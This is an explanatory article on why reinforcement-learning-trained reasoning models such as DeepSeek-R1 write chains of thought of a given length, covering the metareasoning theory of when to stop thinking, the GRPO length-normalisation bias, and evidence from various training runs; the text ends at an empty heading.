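# How reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning decide how long to think

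## What would it mean for a model to spend its thinking well?

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes intermediate text before it gives a final answer, sometimes a few hundred words and sometimes as much as a short book. Developers usually produce such models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question many times, an automatic procedure scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more probable. In the simplest form of this training, nobody sets a length, so how much the model writes is a result of training on the scores. Since 2024, researchers have measured these lengths, tried to reduce them, and disagreed about whether a trained model in any sense weighs the benefit of further thinking against the computation it uses. Judging an answer too long or too short requires a standard for the right length, and artificial intelligence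 research had one well before it had language models.

Language models read and write text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of a longer one. The intermediate text is called the chain of thought, and its tokens are thinking tokens. "Thinking" here means writing this text. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses to answer, as opposed to the computation used to train it, and researchers usually measure it by counting thinking tokens. Researchers still dispute how well the text reflects the computation inside the network, as *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) notes, and a token count can't settle that.

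OpenAI announced o1, the first prominent reasoning model, in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1's accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking when answering. On the 2024 AIME, a competition exam for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems on average with a single attempt at each, against 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. The report's charts plot compute on a logarithmic axis, so a steady climb means that each further gain in accuracy requires multiplying the compute. Another thousand tokens therefore adds less accuracy the more the model has already written, and at some point the gain is presumably too small to justify the extra compute.

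### What the training rewards

An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer passes an automatic check. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) described a large training run built almost entirely on such rewards. For mathematics problems, a program compared the model's final answer with the known one, and for coding problems it ran the model's code against test cases. A second reward, weighted equally, went to attempts that separated the reasoning from the answer in the required format. The reward for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first model in the series, did not depend on what the reasoning contained or how long it ran. The only limit on length was a cap of 32,768 tokens per attempt, which DeepSeek doubled late in the run.

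To turn rewards into changes in the model, DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) had introduced the year before. The model writes a group of answers to the same question (16 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero), and the method scores each answer against the rest of its group:

$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\text{reward} - \text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

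A positive advantage makes an answer's tokens more probable, and a negative one makes them less probable. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and get a reward of 1, while the other 12 get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If 15 of the 16 are right, each right answer gets only about +0.26 and the wrong one gets about −3.87. Because the advantage measures how good an answer is relative to the rest of the group, not in absolute terms, developers tend to sample many more answers per question than older methods required, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

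When all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Implementations avoid this by adding a small constant to the denominator, as *OR Else* (2026) does. The advantages are then zero, so they give the model nothing to learn from the question. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) keeps only questions with at least one right and one wrong answer.

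GRPO with an outcome reward gives every token in an answer the same advantage. Suppose a model reaches the right result at token 600 and then checks it until token 4,000. If the final answer is right, the 600 tokens that found the result and the 3,400 that followed all get the same positive advantage. So do the tokens of another correct answer in the group that stopped at token 600. GRPO therefore compares finished attempts by correctness. It never directly compares stopping at a given point with continuing from there, although good stopping depends on that comparison.

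### The value of one more step

Metareasoning is reasoning about which computations to perform and when to stop. The idea of choosing computations by how much they should improve a decision goes back at least to 1968, when I. J. Good proposed it for controlling search in chess, as Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, recount. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave the idea its standard form. Russell and Wefald (1991), in *Principles of Metareasoning*, treated a computation as an action like any other, one with an expected benefit and a cost. In the one-step version of their approach, and in the notation that Wang uses for reasoning models, the agent should continue as long as

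$$\mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) \mid s_t] - \kappa > 0$$

Here $s_t$ is the agent's state after $t$ steps of thinking, which for a language model is the question plus everything it has written so far. $V(s_t)$ is the expected value of stopping now and giving the best answer currently available. $\mathbb{E}[\,\cdot \mid s_t]$ is the agent's expectation in that state, before it knows how the next step will turn out. $\kappa$ (kappa) is the penalty for one more step, in the same units as $V$. The left-hand side is the value of computation. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues, 2024) says that the agent should stop thinking and act when no available computation has a positive value.

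Experimenters can estimate the value of answering now by interrupting a chain of thought, demanding an answer and grading it. Ni, Abulkhanov and colleagues (2026), in *Same Beliefs, Different Policies*, did this at regular intervals along thousands of chains. They counted a correct answer as 1 and subtracted a penalty for every token written. One of their reference penalties was 0.00001 per token, which makes $\kappa$ equal to 0.01 for a step of 1,000 tokens, so the step must raise the chance of success by more than one percentage point to be worth writing. Whoever pays for the tokens or waits for the answer chooses the penalty, and nothing about the model determines it.

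### Three problems

Suppose a step is a block of 1,000 tokens, a correct answer is worth 1, and $\kappa$ is 0.03. The chances of success below are illustrative, and the example assumes the model estimates them accurately.

| Problem | Chance of success after 0, 1, 2, … blocks | Blocks worth writing | If the answer is worth 10 | If κ is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.95, 0.96 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hard | 0.20, 0.35, 0.45, 0.50, 0.52 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
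| Hopeless | 0.01 throughout | 0 | 0 | 0, but more costs nothing |

On the easy problem, the first block would raise the chance of success by 0.01 but incur a penalty of 0.03, so the model should answer at once. On the hard problem, successive blocks raise the chance by 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02. Only the first three gains exceed the penalty, so the model should write three blocks and then answer, even though the answer has only a 50% chance of being right. On the hopeless problem, no block raises the chance of success, so the model should give up immediately.

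The model thus answers the easiest and hardest of the three problems equally fast. Its answer to the easiest is already almost certainly right, and no amount of writing will get the hardest right. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) handles these two cases separately, with one threshold that ends a chain when the model is confident and another that ends it when the problem looks unsolvable. The first threshold can let a wrong answer through, and the second can end the chain when a little more work would have solved the problem.

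Using three blocks on the hard problem brings the expected number of correct answers across all three problems to 1.46. Dividing the same three blocks evenly, one per problem, brings it to only 1.32. A policy of thinking longer when success is less likely would do even worse, because it would use most of its tokens on the hopeless problem.

Now suppose a correct answer is worth 10. Every gain grows tenfold, while the penalty for each block stays at 0.03. The first block on the easy problem now gains 0.10, which is more than the penalty, so the model should write it. On the hard problem, the fourth block is now worth writing, and perhaps further blocks beyond the end of the table. No block is worth writing on the hopeless problem, because the gain is still zero.

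Setting $\kappa$ to 0 instead has a similar effect on the first two problems, because any gain, however small, now justifies another block. On the hopeless problem the value of another block is exactly zero, so a model that stops at once and a model that writes until it hits the length cap do equally well. This last column corresponds to training with an outcome reward and no penalty for length. Indifference to length doesn't yet explain why answers grew longer over the course of DeepSeek's training, because it doesn't favor longer answers. But it does mean that a model can run on at great length without losing any reward.

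Real accuracy curves look something like the hard problem's. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, tested a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 60 AIME problems at a range of token budgets. They held the model to each budget by adding the word "Wait" when it tried to finish early and cutting it off when the budget ran out. Accuracy was 28.2% at 500 tokens, 37.8% at 2,000, 46.5% at 4,000, 50.2% at 6,000, 53.8% at 8,000 and 55.8% at 12,000, and then 54.9% at 16,000. With the illustrative prices from above, a further thousand tokens has to bring three percentage points. It does so up to about 4,000 tokens and not afterwards. If a correct answer is worth 10, the bar drops to 0.3 points and the model should continue to about 12,000. So a change in the stakes alone, with the same model and the same problems, triples the right amount of thinking. (The calculation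 treats the 60 problems as a block. An allocation that told them apart could do better.)

The theory's ideal agent would never expect the dip at the end of the curve, because it can always keep its earlier answer if more thinking fails to improve on it. Its expected gain from thinking is therefore never negative, leaving aside the time and compute used. A language model, however, may abandon a correct answer as it keeps thinking. Zhou and colleagues report that the dip is statistically significant, but 0.9 points is about half of one problem in 60, so the dip alone deserves little weight. The evidence for the flattening before it is much stronger.

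### Expected gain is not difficulty

A good reasoner will often think longer on harder problems, because easy problems leave little to gain, but difficulty matters only through its effect on the expected gain from more thinking. Wang makes this point about single attempts as well as whole problems. At the same level of difficulty, a model can be justified in persisting while a promising next step remains and in quitting once the promising steps have run out.

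A theorem from Hay and colleagues helps to distinguish a problem's difficulty from the value of thinking about it further. It shows that, under the best possible policy, the expected number of computations can't exceed the value of perfect information, meaning being told the right answer, divided by the cost of one computation. If a right answer is worth 1 and each block costs 0.03, being told the answer would add 0.05 on the easy problem, 0.80 on the hard one and 0.99 on the hopeless one, which gives ceilings of about 1.7, 27 and 33 blocks. The hopeless problem has the highest ceiling, even though the best policy would spend no blocks on it. Difficulty measures how much room there is for improvement, while the rule depends on how much improvement to expect from the next step.

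Uncertainty is misleading in the same way. A model may give its current answer a 20% chance of being right because it is one step from a better one, or because it has tried everything it can do. A stopping rule based only on confidence in the current answer would treat these two situations identically. To tell them apart, Ni and colleagues train a small predictor on the model's internal activity to estimate whether a right answer will become available later in the chain. Their stopping method uses this estimate alongside the chance that the current answer is right.

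The standard also applies before the outcome is known, so a long chain that ends in a wrong answer may still have been worth writing. On the hard problem above, half of all well-judged attempts fail after 3,000 tokens. A collection of long failures is therefore not enough to show that a model thinks badly. One would also have to estimate the chances of success while the model was thinking and show that it kept going when they were poor.

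### When one step is not enough

A known defect of the one-step rule is that it can stop too early when progress takes several blocks. Suppose the chance of success on another problem is 0.20 at the start, 0.20 after one block, 0.20 after two and 0.80 after three. This might be a proof that needs two lemmas before the conclusion becomes apparent. The first block doesn't raise the chance of success and carries a penalty of 0.03, so a model that looks one step ahead stops immediately, with an expected worth of 0.20. If it had written all three blocks, its expected worth would have been 0.80 minus 0.09, or 0.71.

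Some of this depends on the step size. If a single step were 3,000 tokens long, the one-step rule would count the whole gain and the model would continue thinking. With single-token steps, the model would stop almost everywhere because one token rarely changes the answer, which is one reason to apply the rule to substantial chunks of text.

Russell and Wefald's *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* showed that the assumption behind the one-step rule, that each computation can be valued as if it were the last, fails in general. They still used the rule in a program for the board game Othello, which soundly beat a standard search program while examining significantly fewer positions. The alternative is to value a step by everything it might lead to, including later decisions about whether to stop, but working this out can take a lot of computation, possibly more than the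 thinking itself. Conitzer (2003), in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, proved with a co-author that choosing a limited number of deliberation steps optimally is NP-hard even in a restricted case, which means that no known method solves it efficiently as the problem grows.

The one-step rule errs only by stopping too early. Hay and colleagues proved that whenever it favours another computation, the best possible policy computes too, because if one more step followed by stopping beats stopping now, the best plan that begins by continuing must also beat it. When the rule favours stopping, the best policy may still continue, as the lemma problem shows. Stopping is guaranteed to be right if the rule would also favour stopping in every state the agent could reach from here. On the hard problem with $\kappa$ at 0.03, stopping after three blocks is right if all later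 gains stay below 0.03.

A model has thought too little if it stops when the next block would still have been worth its tokens, whatever one assumes about later steps. It is harder to tell whether a model has thought too much. If it continues when the next block alone is not worth its tokens, it may be wasting them, or it may be partway through work that improves accuracy several blocks later. Only the accuracy further along the chain can distinguish the two.

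## Why do chains of thought grow longer during training?

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew longer during training even though its reward did not depend on length. DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that it had trained to continue text but not yet to answer questions, and trained it with GRPO for 10,400 steps. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. *DeepSeek-R1* describes this growth as "an intrinsic development within the model" and says that outside adjustments did not cause it.

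Late in the run, at step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the limit on each attempt to 65,536 tokens, and average length and accuracy both jumped. An attempt that hits the limit usually ends without a final answer, so it earns no reward for correctness, even if its reasoning was sound up to that point. The higher limit presumably let some of those attempts finish and earn that reward.

Accuracy on the 2024 AIME started at 15.6%. DeepSeek's preprint of January 2025 gives a final score of 71.0%, and the version that *Nature* published later that year gives 77.9%. The later figure is preferable because it comes from the revised account and matches the supplement to the *Nature* article, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). The supplement also breaks down progress on MATH, a collection of competition problems graded from level 1 to level 5. Accuracy soon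 reached 90–95% on levels 1 to 3 and stayed there. It rose from about 78% to 95% on level 4 and from about 55% to 90% on level 5.

DeepSeek also counted ten words that suggest second thoughts, including "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found that their count rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000, around when the cap doubled.

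These counts are less striking given how much the whole text grew. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran both the base model and the finished DeepSeek-R1-Zero on 500 MATH questions. They measured the answers as strings of text, not in tokens. The average length rose from 621 to 4,965 for correct answers and from 1,039 to 8,206 for wrong ones, about eightfold in both cases. If DeepSeek's counts come from comparable text, the reflective words may have increased only in proportion to the rest of the text.

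DeepSeek's explanation is that longer thinking solves more problems, so rewarding solved problems lengthens the thinking. Liu and colleagues proposed that the formula for turning rewards into updates penalizes long wrong answers only lightly. A third explanation, from work published in January 2026, is that habits learned on hard problems spread to easy ones. All three could be true at once, but they make different predictions. If longer thinking solves more problems, length and accuracy should rise and level off together. If the formula is responsible, wrong answers should lengthen most. If habits spread, answers should lengthen even on questions the model could no longer improve on.

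### When longer attempts earn more

GRPO trains a model on its own answers, so it can make self-checking common only if the model already checks its work now and then. Liu and colleagues looked for self-checking in DeepSeek-V3-Base, using the same 500 questions and DeepSeek's own prompt format. Keyword searches produce many false positives ("check again" can be a step in a routine calculation), so they combined them with a second language model's reading of the answers. The base model produced a fair amount of self-checking before any reinforcement learning. In one answer it wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking" and started again. Nearly all the other base models they tested did something similar.

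The habit probably came from base models' training text. DeepSeek acknowledges in the *Nature* supplement that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, although it did not add such text deliberately. The pages also included a lot of mathematics and code. Reinforcement learning then made the habit more frequent, as Liu and colleagues confirmed by comparing the base model with DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

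An outcome reward could lengthen chains of thought even if it doesn't depend on length. Suppose half of a model's attempts at a hard question include a check, and that the checked attempts are right 40% of the time and the unchecked ones 20%. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the group's mean reward will be about 0.30. The checked attempts will score 0.10 above the mean on average and the unchecked ones 0.10 below, so the update makes checking more common. This lengthens the chains of thought because checks take up tokens. On an easy question that the model answers correctly with or without a check, every reward equals the mean, so the update doesn't favor or discourage checking.

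The growth should therefore come from hard questions. This fits the results on MATH, where most of the gain in accuracy came at levels 4 and 5, and DeepSeek's finding that the later model, DeepSeek-R1, writes more on harder problems. But this support is weak, because the easy levels had little room to improve, and accuracy and length rising together doesn't show that one caused the other.

Changing the cap on length gives better evidence. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned to write long chains by imitation. Training began with a cap of 8,000 tokens. The model's chains shrank to fit, and its accuracy dropped and took between 1,000 and 2,000 steps to recover. The developers then raised the cap to 16,000 tokens. Within 500 steps, the average answer grew from about 4,000 tokens to 6,500, and accuracy on the 2024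 AIME rose from 55% to 62%. Then both levelled off. This is what one would expect if length follows reward, since the answers lengthened when longer attempts could start to earn reward and stopped lengthening when accuracy stopped improving.

In the first stage, however, the model regained its accuracy after the initial drop while still under the smaller cap, so at least some of the text it had lost contributed little to accuracy.

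Before training its largest model, DeepSeek tried the same approach on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Their answers also grew longer, but the longer answers tended to repeat themselves, and accuracy on the AIME did not improve meaningfully. DeepSeek concludes that reinforcement learning from a base model works only if the base model is capable enough. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why the small models' answers grew. If the extra thinking did little for accuracy, the growth must have had another cause.

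Self-checking also does not reliably help DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model that DeepSeek did succeed with. Liu and colleagues took the questions on which the model checked itself in at least one of eight attempts, sampled 100 answers to each, and compared the accuracy of answers with and without self-checking. On nearly half of the questions, the answers with self-checking were no more accurate. The comparison probably understates the benefit of self-checking somewhat, because a model may check its work most often when an attempt is already going badly. It also covers only the finished model. Liu and colleagues allow that self-checking may have helped earlier in training, by leading the model to try approaches it would otherwise have missed.

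Rewarding a model for thinking longer does not necessarily make it more accurate. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) tried several ways of rewarding length. All of them lengthened the answers, but all except one noticeably hurt performance. The researchers read samples and found that fewer answers were finished as length grew. *Logic-RL* (2025) compares two models with the same starting point and training algorithm but different settings and training questions, and concludes that length growth accompanies better reasoning but does not directly cause it.

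Both results are consistent with some long attempts receiving more reward. A length reward reinforces all extra text, useful or not, whereas an outcome reward reinforces it only when the answer is correct. But the two studies show that a rising length curve can't be treated as a measure of improving thought.

### A bias in the formula

All the tokens in an answer share one advantage under GRPO, but how far that advantage moves the model is a separate matter. In the version that DeepSeek published in 2024, the update divides each answer's contribution by the answer's length. Leaving out the clipping that limits the size of each update, the direction of the update for one question is

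$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{A_k}{L_k}\sum_{t=1}^{L_k}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{k,t})$$

$N$ is the number of answers in the group, $L_k$ is the number of tokens in answer $k$, and $A_k$ is its advantage. $\pi_\theta(y_{k,t})$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ gives to $y_{k,t}$, the token at position $t$ of answer $k$, given the question and the tokens before it. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction in which to change the parameters to make that token more probable. Each token's weight is therefore $A_k/L_k$, multiplied by a factor of $1/N$ that is the same for all answers.

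Suppose a group has four answers, two right and two wrong. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantage is +1 for each right answer and −1 for each wrong one. The lengths are illustrative.

| Answer | Tokens | Advantage | Weight on each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, short | 200 | +1 | +0.005 |
| Right, long | 400 | +1 | +0.0025 |
| Wrong, short | 200 | −1 | −0.005 |
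| Wrong, long | 2,000 | −1 | −0.0005 |

Each token of the long wrong answer gets a tenth of the penalty on each token of the short one. Having ten times as many tokens does not make the long answer's penalty equal to the short one's. In ordinary policy-gradient training, the family of methods GRPO belongs to, an answer's reward multiplies the sum of the gradients over all its tokens, so dividing that sum by the answer's length has the same effect as dividing the reward by its length. The last column of the table therefore gives the rewards the model is in effect training on. The penalty for a wrong answer is 0.005 if it is short and 0.0005 if it is long, although the checker marked both simply as wrong.

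Among right answers, the update favours shorter ones instead, and the short one gets twice as much credit as the long one. Whether the average length rises depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. On a question that the model usually fails, most answers in the group are wrong, and the update mostly favours the longer wrong answers. On a question that it usually gets right, the update mostly favours the shorter right answers.

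Xiao, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Fast-Slow Thinking for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning*, found this pattern in a model that answers geometry questions about images. They sorted the questions by how often the model solved them in eight attempts and trained a separate copy of the model on each group. The copy trained only on hard questions wrote much longer answers and became only marginally more accurate, while the copy trained only on easy questions wrote shorter answers and still improved. Xiao and colleagues attribute both changes in length to the division by length. The first copy's small gain in accuracy supports this explanation, because one would expect a larger gain if useful thinking had lengthened its answers. They did not repeat the comparison without the division, so the explanation remains an inference.

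Liu and colleagues' corrected method, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), removes GRPO's division by length and by the group's standard deviation. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on MATH questions with each method. Length rose with reward under both, but answers kept getting longer under GRPO after the reward had begun to level off, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On five mathematics benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO wrote much shorter wrong answers than the one trained with GRPO and was about as accurate.

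So part of the growth remained after the correction. Useful thinking is the obvious candidate to explain the early increase in that run, which came as reward rose. The later increase, after reward growth had slowed, seems to come from the formula. Liu and colleagues found a similar contrast with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Under GRPO, its length and accuracy rose together, much as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's had, but Dr. GRPO removed much of the increase in length. Someone who saw only the GRPO run might have concluded that the model was learning to reason at length.

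Dr. GRPO removes two divisions at once, one by answer length and one by the standard deviation of a question's rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always fails or almost always solves. A question with one right answer in 16 has a standard deviation of about 0.24, against 0.5 for a question with eight, so the division scales up the weight of its answers about twice as much. If nearly all of the answers are wrong, that extra weight falls on a group in which dividing by length favours long answers. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the difference comes from each division, although dividing by length affects length more directly.

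The same doubt applies to many replications of DeepSeek's result. Some used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method that trains a second model to estimate how well an answer is going. The published PPO formula doesn't divide by the length of the answer, but Liu and colleagues inspected five popular open-source programs for training language models this way and found that all five did. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from the earlier stage of training, where it is harmless because every block of text has the same length.

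PPO can also hold length down, as DeepSeek points out in the *Nature* supplement. It usually subtracts a penalty from the reward at each token for drifting away from a reference model. These penalties add up, so a longer answer tends to lose more reward. GRPO moves the penalty out of the reward to another part of the formula, which may remove this unintended restraint on length.

In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) attribute the growth to the combination of two features of GRPO: it spreads credit evenly over all the tokens in an answer, and it scales that credit by length. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Under GRPO, wrong answers shortened at first and then lengthened substantially, while right answers lengthened only slightly. When they trained the model only on its right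 answers, length stayed roughly constant.

This supports the claim that learning from wrong answers is what lengthens them. It gives less reason to blame the even spreading of credit, because Dr. GRPO spreads credit evenly too, and its lengths did not run away. Avoiding wrong answers also had a price in this experiment. Training on right answers alone brought the model to 53.6% on Countdown, compared with 71.4% under GRPO. (On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the gap was only about three points, and a smaller model did better on Countdown with right answers alone.)

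The bias from dividing by length may not explain why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's chains of thought grew. The formula printed in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each answer as a whole and doesn't divide by length. If DeepSeek's code followed that formula, the bias was absent from the best-known example of length growth. But the printed formula may be shorthand for the 2024 version, which does divide by length, and the paper doesn't make clear which one the code used.

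Right answers also grew as much as wrong ones. On its own, dividing by length should shorten right answers, or at least lengthen them less. Only a small part of the growth can come from DeepSeek-R1-Zero solving many hard questions that the base model failed, which take longer to answer. The base model's wrong answers averaged 1,039 in length, so even if all of them had become right without growing, the average right answer would have stayed below that figure. Instead, it reached 4,965. Leaving aside answers cut off by the length limit, which Liu and colleagues excluded, right answers to comparable questions must have grown nearly fivefold.

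The formula doesn't always lengthen answers, either. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), researchers trained a model to answer questions about sound. Under plain GRPO, its answers shrank to nearly zero tokens. The researchers attributed this to the outcome reward, which terse answers without any reasoning were enough to maximize. When they used their own richer reward without its length penalty, the answers grew until training became unstable. Whether answers grew or shrank thus depended on what was rewarded. Dividing by length may have sped up the collapse, since it favours the shortest right answers.

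### Growth on questions the model had already solved

Average length can also rise without any change in how the model treats each question. Many training programs leave out questions that the model has already solved, so the remaining questions get harder as training goes on and the average answer gets longer. *Dynamics-Predictive Sampling for Active RL Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes this point about a method that drops solved questions. It also notes that models often write until they approach the length limit when they can't solve a problem. A few such problems in a batch can greatly raise its average length.

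Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Length Shift*, avoided this problem by tracking the length of the model's answers to a fixed set of questions, all of which it had answered correctly in every sampled attempt at the start of training. When every attempt is correct, attempts at such questions have zero advantage, so they did not directly train the model to write more. Its answers to them still grew longer, which Wu and colleagues call a length shift.

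They found the growth in both training questions and separate test questions. The test questions are better evidence that training on some questions lengthens the answers to others. A training question that the model always gets right at the start may occasionally come out wrong later, and then it produces some signal of its own. But a test question never enters training, so its longer answers must have come from training on other questions.

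Wu and colleagues also tracked words such as "wait" and "however", which often begin a new stretch of reasoning. These became more frequent both on easy questions, which the model always got right, and on hard ones, which it got right less than 60% of the time, but the increase was larger on the hard questions. Wu and colleagues infer that training on hard questions makes the model more likely to write such words on all questions. The model uses the same parameters for both kinds of question, so an update that makes "wait" more probable after a doubtful step in a hard proof can also make it more probable after a sound step in simple arithmetic. Once the model has written "wait", it tends to continue with text that naturally follows that word.

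This chain of events is plausible, but the measurements only show that answer length and the frequency of these words rose together. Longer answers would contain more of these words even if something else had lengthened them. To show that the words cause the growth, someone would have to suppress them during training and see whether answers to easy problems still grew longer.

Answers to the already-solved questions also grew under supervised training. Wu and colleagues trained a second copy of the same base model to imitate written examples, with no rewards or advantages, so GRPO's division by length can't have caused this growth. Presumably the examples contained long chains and the model picked up their style, whatever the question. The result makes the spreading of habits more credible, because it shows that a model can carry length over to questions that don't need it under quite different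 kinds of training. It doesn't show that the same thing happened in the reinforcement-learning run.

Even if the habit of writing long answers spreads from hard questions to solved ones, that can't explain how the growth begins, because something else must first lengthen the answers to hard questions. The cause could be useful thinking, or it could be GRPO's division by length, which penalizes long wrong answers less per token. The version of GRPO in Wu and colleagues' paper includes this division, so their experiment can't separate the two causes. Tracking the same solved questions under Dr. GRPO, which removes the division, would help. If the answers still lengthened, the habit would have spread from thinking that earned reward. If they stayed short, the division by length would be the more likely cause.

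The length shift does, however, explain why answers to easy questions grow, which the other two explanations do not. A right answer to an easy question gains nothing from extra text, and the formula favours the shorter of two right answers. Answers to easy questions grew in Wu and colleagues' experiment, and very probably in DeepSeek-R1-Zero too, given how far its right answers lengthened. The finding led Wu and colleagues to a training remedy that trims the longest answers to questions the model always solves.

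### Runs where accuracy rose and length did not

Reinforcement learning often improves accuracy without making chains of thought longer, so longer chains can't be the only way it improves reasoning. The clearest figures come from DeepScaleR, a project that applied reinforcement learning to a small model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Wu and colleagues tested the model before and after reinforcement learning under the same conditions, with a limit of 32,768 tokens and 32 attempts per problem.

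| Benchmark | Accuracy before and after | Average tokens before and after |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30.0% → 40.3% | 15,498 → 9,430 |
| AIME 2025 | 23.5% → 30.2% | 15,604 → 9,778 |
| AMC | 64.1% → 73.8% | 10,316 → 5,538 |
| MATH-500 | 84.0% → 88.9% | 5,483 → 3,102 |

Accuracy rose on all four benchmarks while answers became 37% to 46% shorter. A length cap during training may have caused some of the shortening, as it did in the first stage of AceReason-Nemotron.

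Whether chains grow probably depends on the model that training starts from. Reinforcement learning lengthened the short answers of DeepSeek-V3-Base, but it shortened those of the model behind DeepScaleR, which had learned to imitate the very long chains of a much stronger model. Both changes would make sense if training moved each model towards the length that earned it the most reward under its length cap. A training formula that always lengthened answers could explain only the change in DeepSeek-V3-Base.

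Models can also improve a lot under a short cap on response length. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with Dr. GRPO and tested it with a limit of 3,000 tokens. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 16.7% to 43.3%, or from five problems to thirteen out of 30. That is a small test, but the model's average over five benchmarks also rose, from 26.5% to 51.4%. Before training, the model already averaged 38.2% when given only the question, without the usual prompt format. Reinforcement learning was therefore partly recovering an ability that the prompt had suppressed, which requires no extra thinking.

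In models that work with images, accuracy routinely seems to rise without chains of thought growing longer. When Xiao and colleagues applied GRPO to such a model, its accuracy improved noticeably but its chains did not lengthen. They cite other projects in which reinforcement learning changed length by between −20% and +10%. When they added rewards that favoured either longer or shorter correct answers, length changed a lot but accuracy changed little. Perhaps these problems depend more on reading a diagram correctly than on reasoning about it at length. If so, longer attempts would earn little extra reward.

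*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that brevity and accuracy go together. It notes that reinforcement learning often shortens answers without any length penalty, especially early in training, and it reports that right answers tend to be much shorter than wrong ones. For one 7-billion-parameter model, right answers on MATH-500 averaged 3,204 tokens and wrong ones 10,436. The observation about training is useful, but the gap between right and wrong answers is weak evidence about how length affects accuracy, because hard problems produce both longer answers and more failures. A fair test would compare right and wrong answers to the same question, and even then a long answer might result from the model's difficulty with the question rather than cause the error.

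The runs favour the view that length grows when longer attempts earn more reward, though this depends on the model, the task and the cap. That view fits the growth that Dr. GRPO left in place, the levelling-off in AceReason-Nemotron, and the shortening in DeepScaleR. It doesn't fit the growth that continued after reward had slowed, or the repetitive answers of DeepSeek's small models. The division by length explains the continued growth well and may explain the repetitive answers, and the experiment with Dr. GRPO makes it the best-tested of the three explanations. The spread of habits has the least experimental support so far, since it rests mainly on one set of measurements, but nothing else accounts for longer answers to questions the model had already mastered.

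It remains unknown how much each cause contributed to the growth in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's chains of thought. Useful thinking very likely accounts for some of it, because the model's accuracy rose so far and so much of the gain was on hard problems. Its right answers also grew longer by more than the formula alone can explain. Training the model again with and without the division by length, while tracking a fixed set of easy questions, would answer much of what remains uncertain. A large laboratory could afford this, since the original run took about 101,000 hours of GPU time, which DeepSeek prices at $202,000.

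## Do trained models think longer on harder problems?

DeepSeek-R1 thinks longer on harder competition problems, using fewer than 7,000 thinking tokens on simple ones and more than 18,000 on the hardest ones it solves. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* reports this result for 366 problems from 93 mathematics competitions held in 2024. DeepSeek graded difficulty by the share of attempts that succeeded. The model averaged 8,793 tokens over the whole set and solved 61.8% of the problems, while GPT-4o, which doesn't write a long chain of thought, averaged 711 tokens and solved 24.7%. DeepSeek says its model tends to need fewer than 100 tokens for a question like "1 + 1 = ?".

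According to DeepSeek, the model checks its steps and tries another approach when one fails. More approaches fail on a hard problem, so the chain gets longer. If that is right, the model needn't judge a problem's difficulty in advance, because the length can depend on how many approaches fail. DeepSeek also suspects that the gap in length between easy and hard problems would widen if training explicitly accounted for a token budget.

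The published curve counts only the tokens DeepSeek-R1 used to reach correct answers. It therefore leaves out problems the model never solved, and can't show whether the model stops early on those or keeps writing until it reaches the token limit. On problems it solved only occasionally, the successful attempts may have been unusually short, since wrong answers generally run longer than right ones. The real difference in token use between easy and hard problems is probably larger than the curve suggests.

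Grading difficulty by success rate also counts a problem as hard if the model often fails because it loses track of its reasoning in a long chain. Testing whether chains lengthen with difficulty therefore requires a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the model's performance.

### Where people take longer

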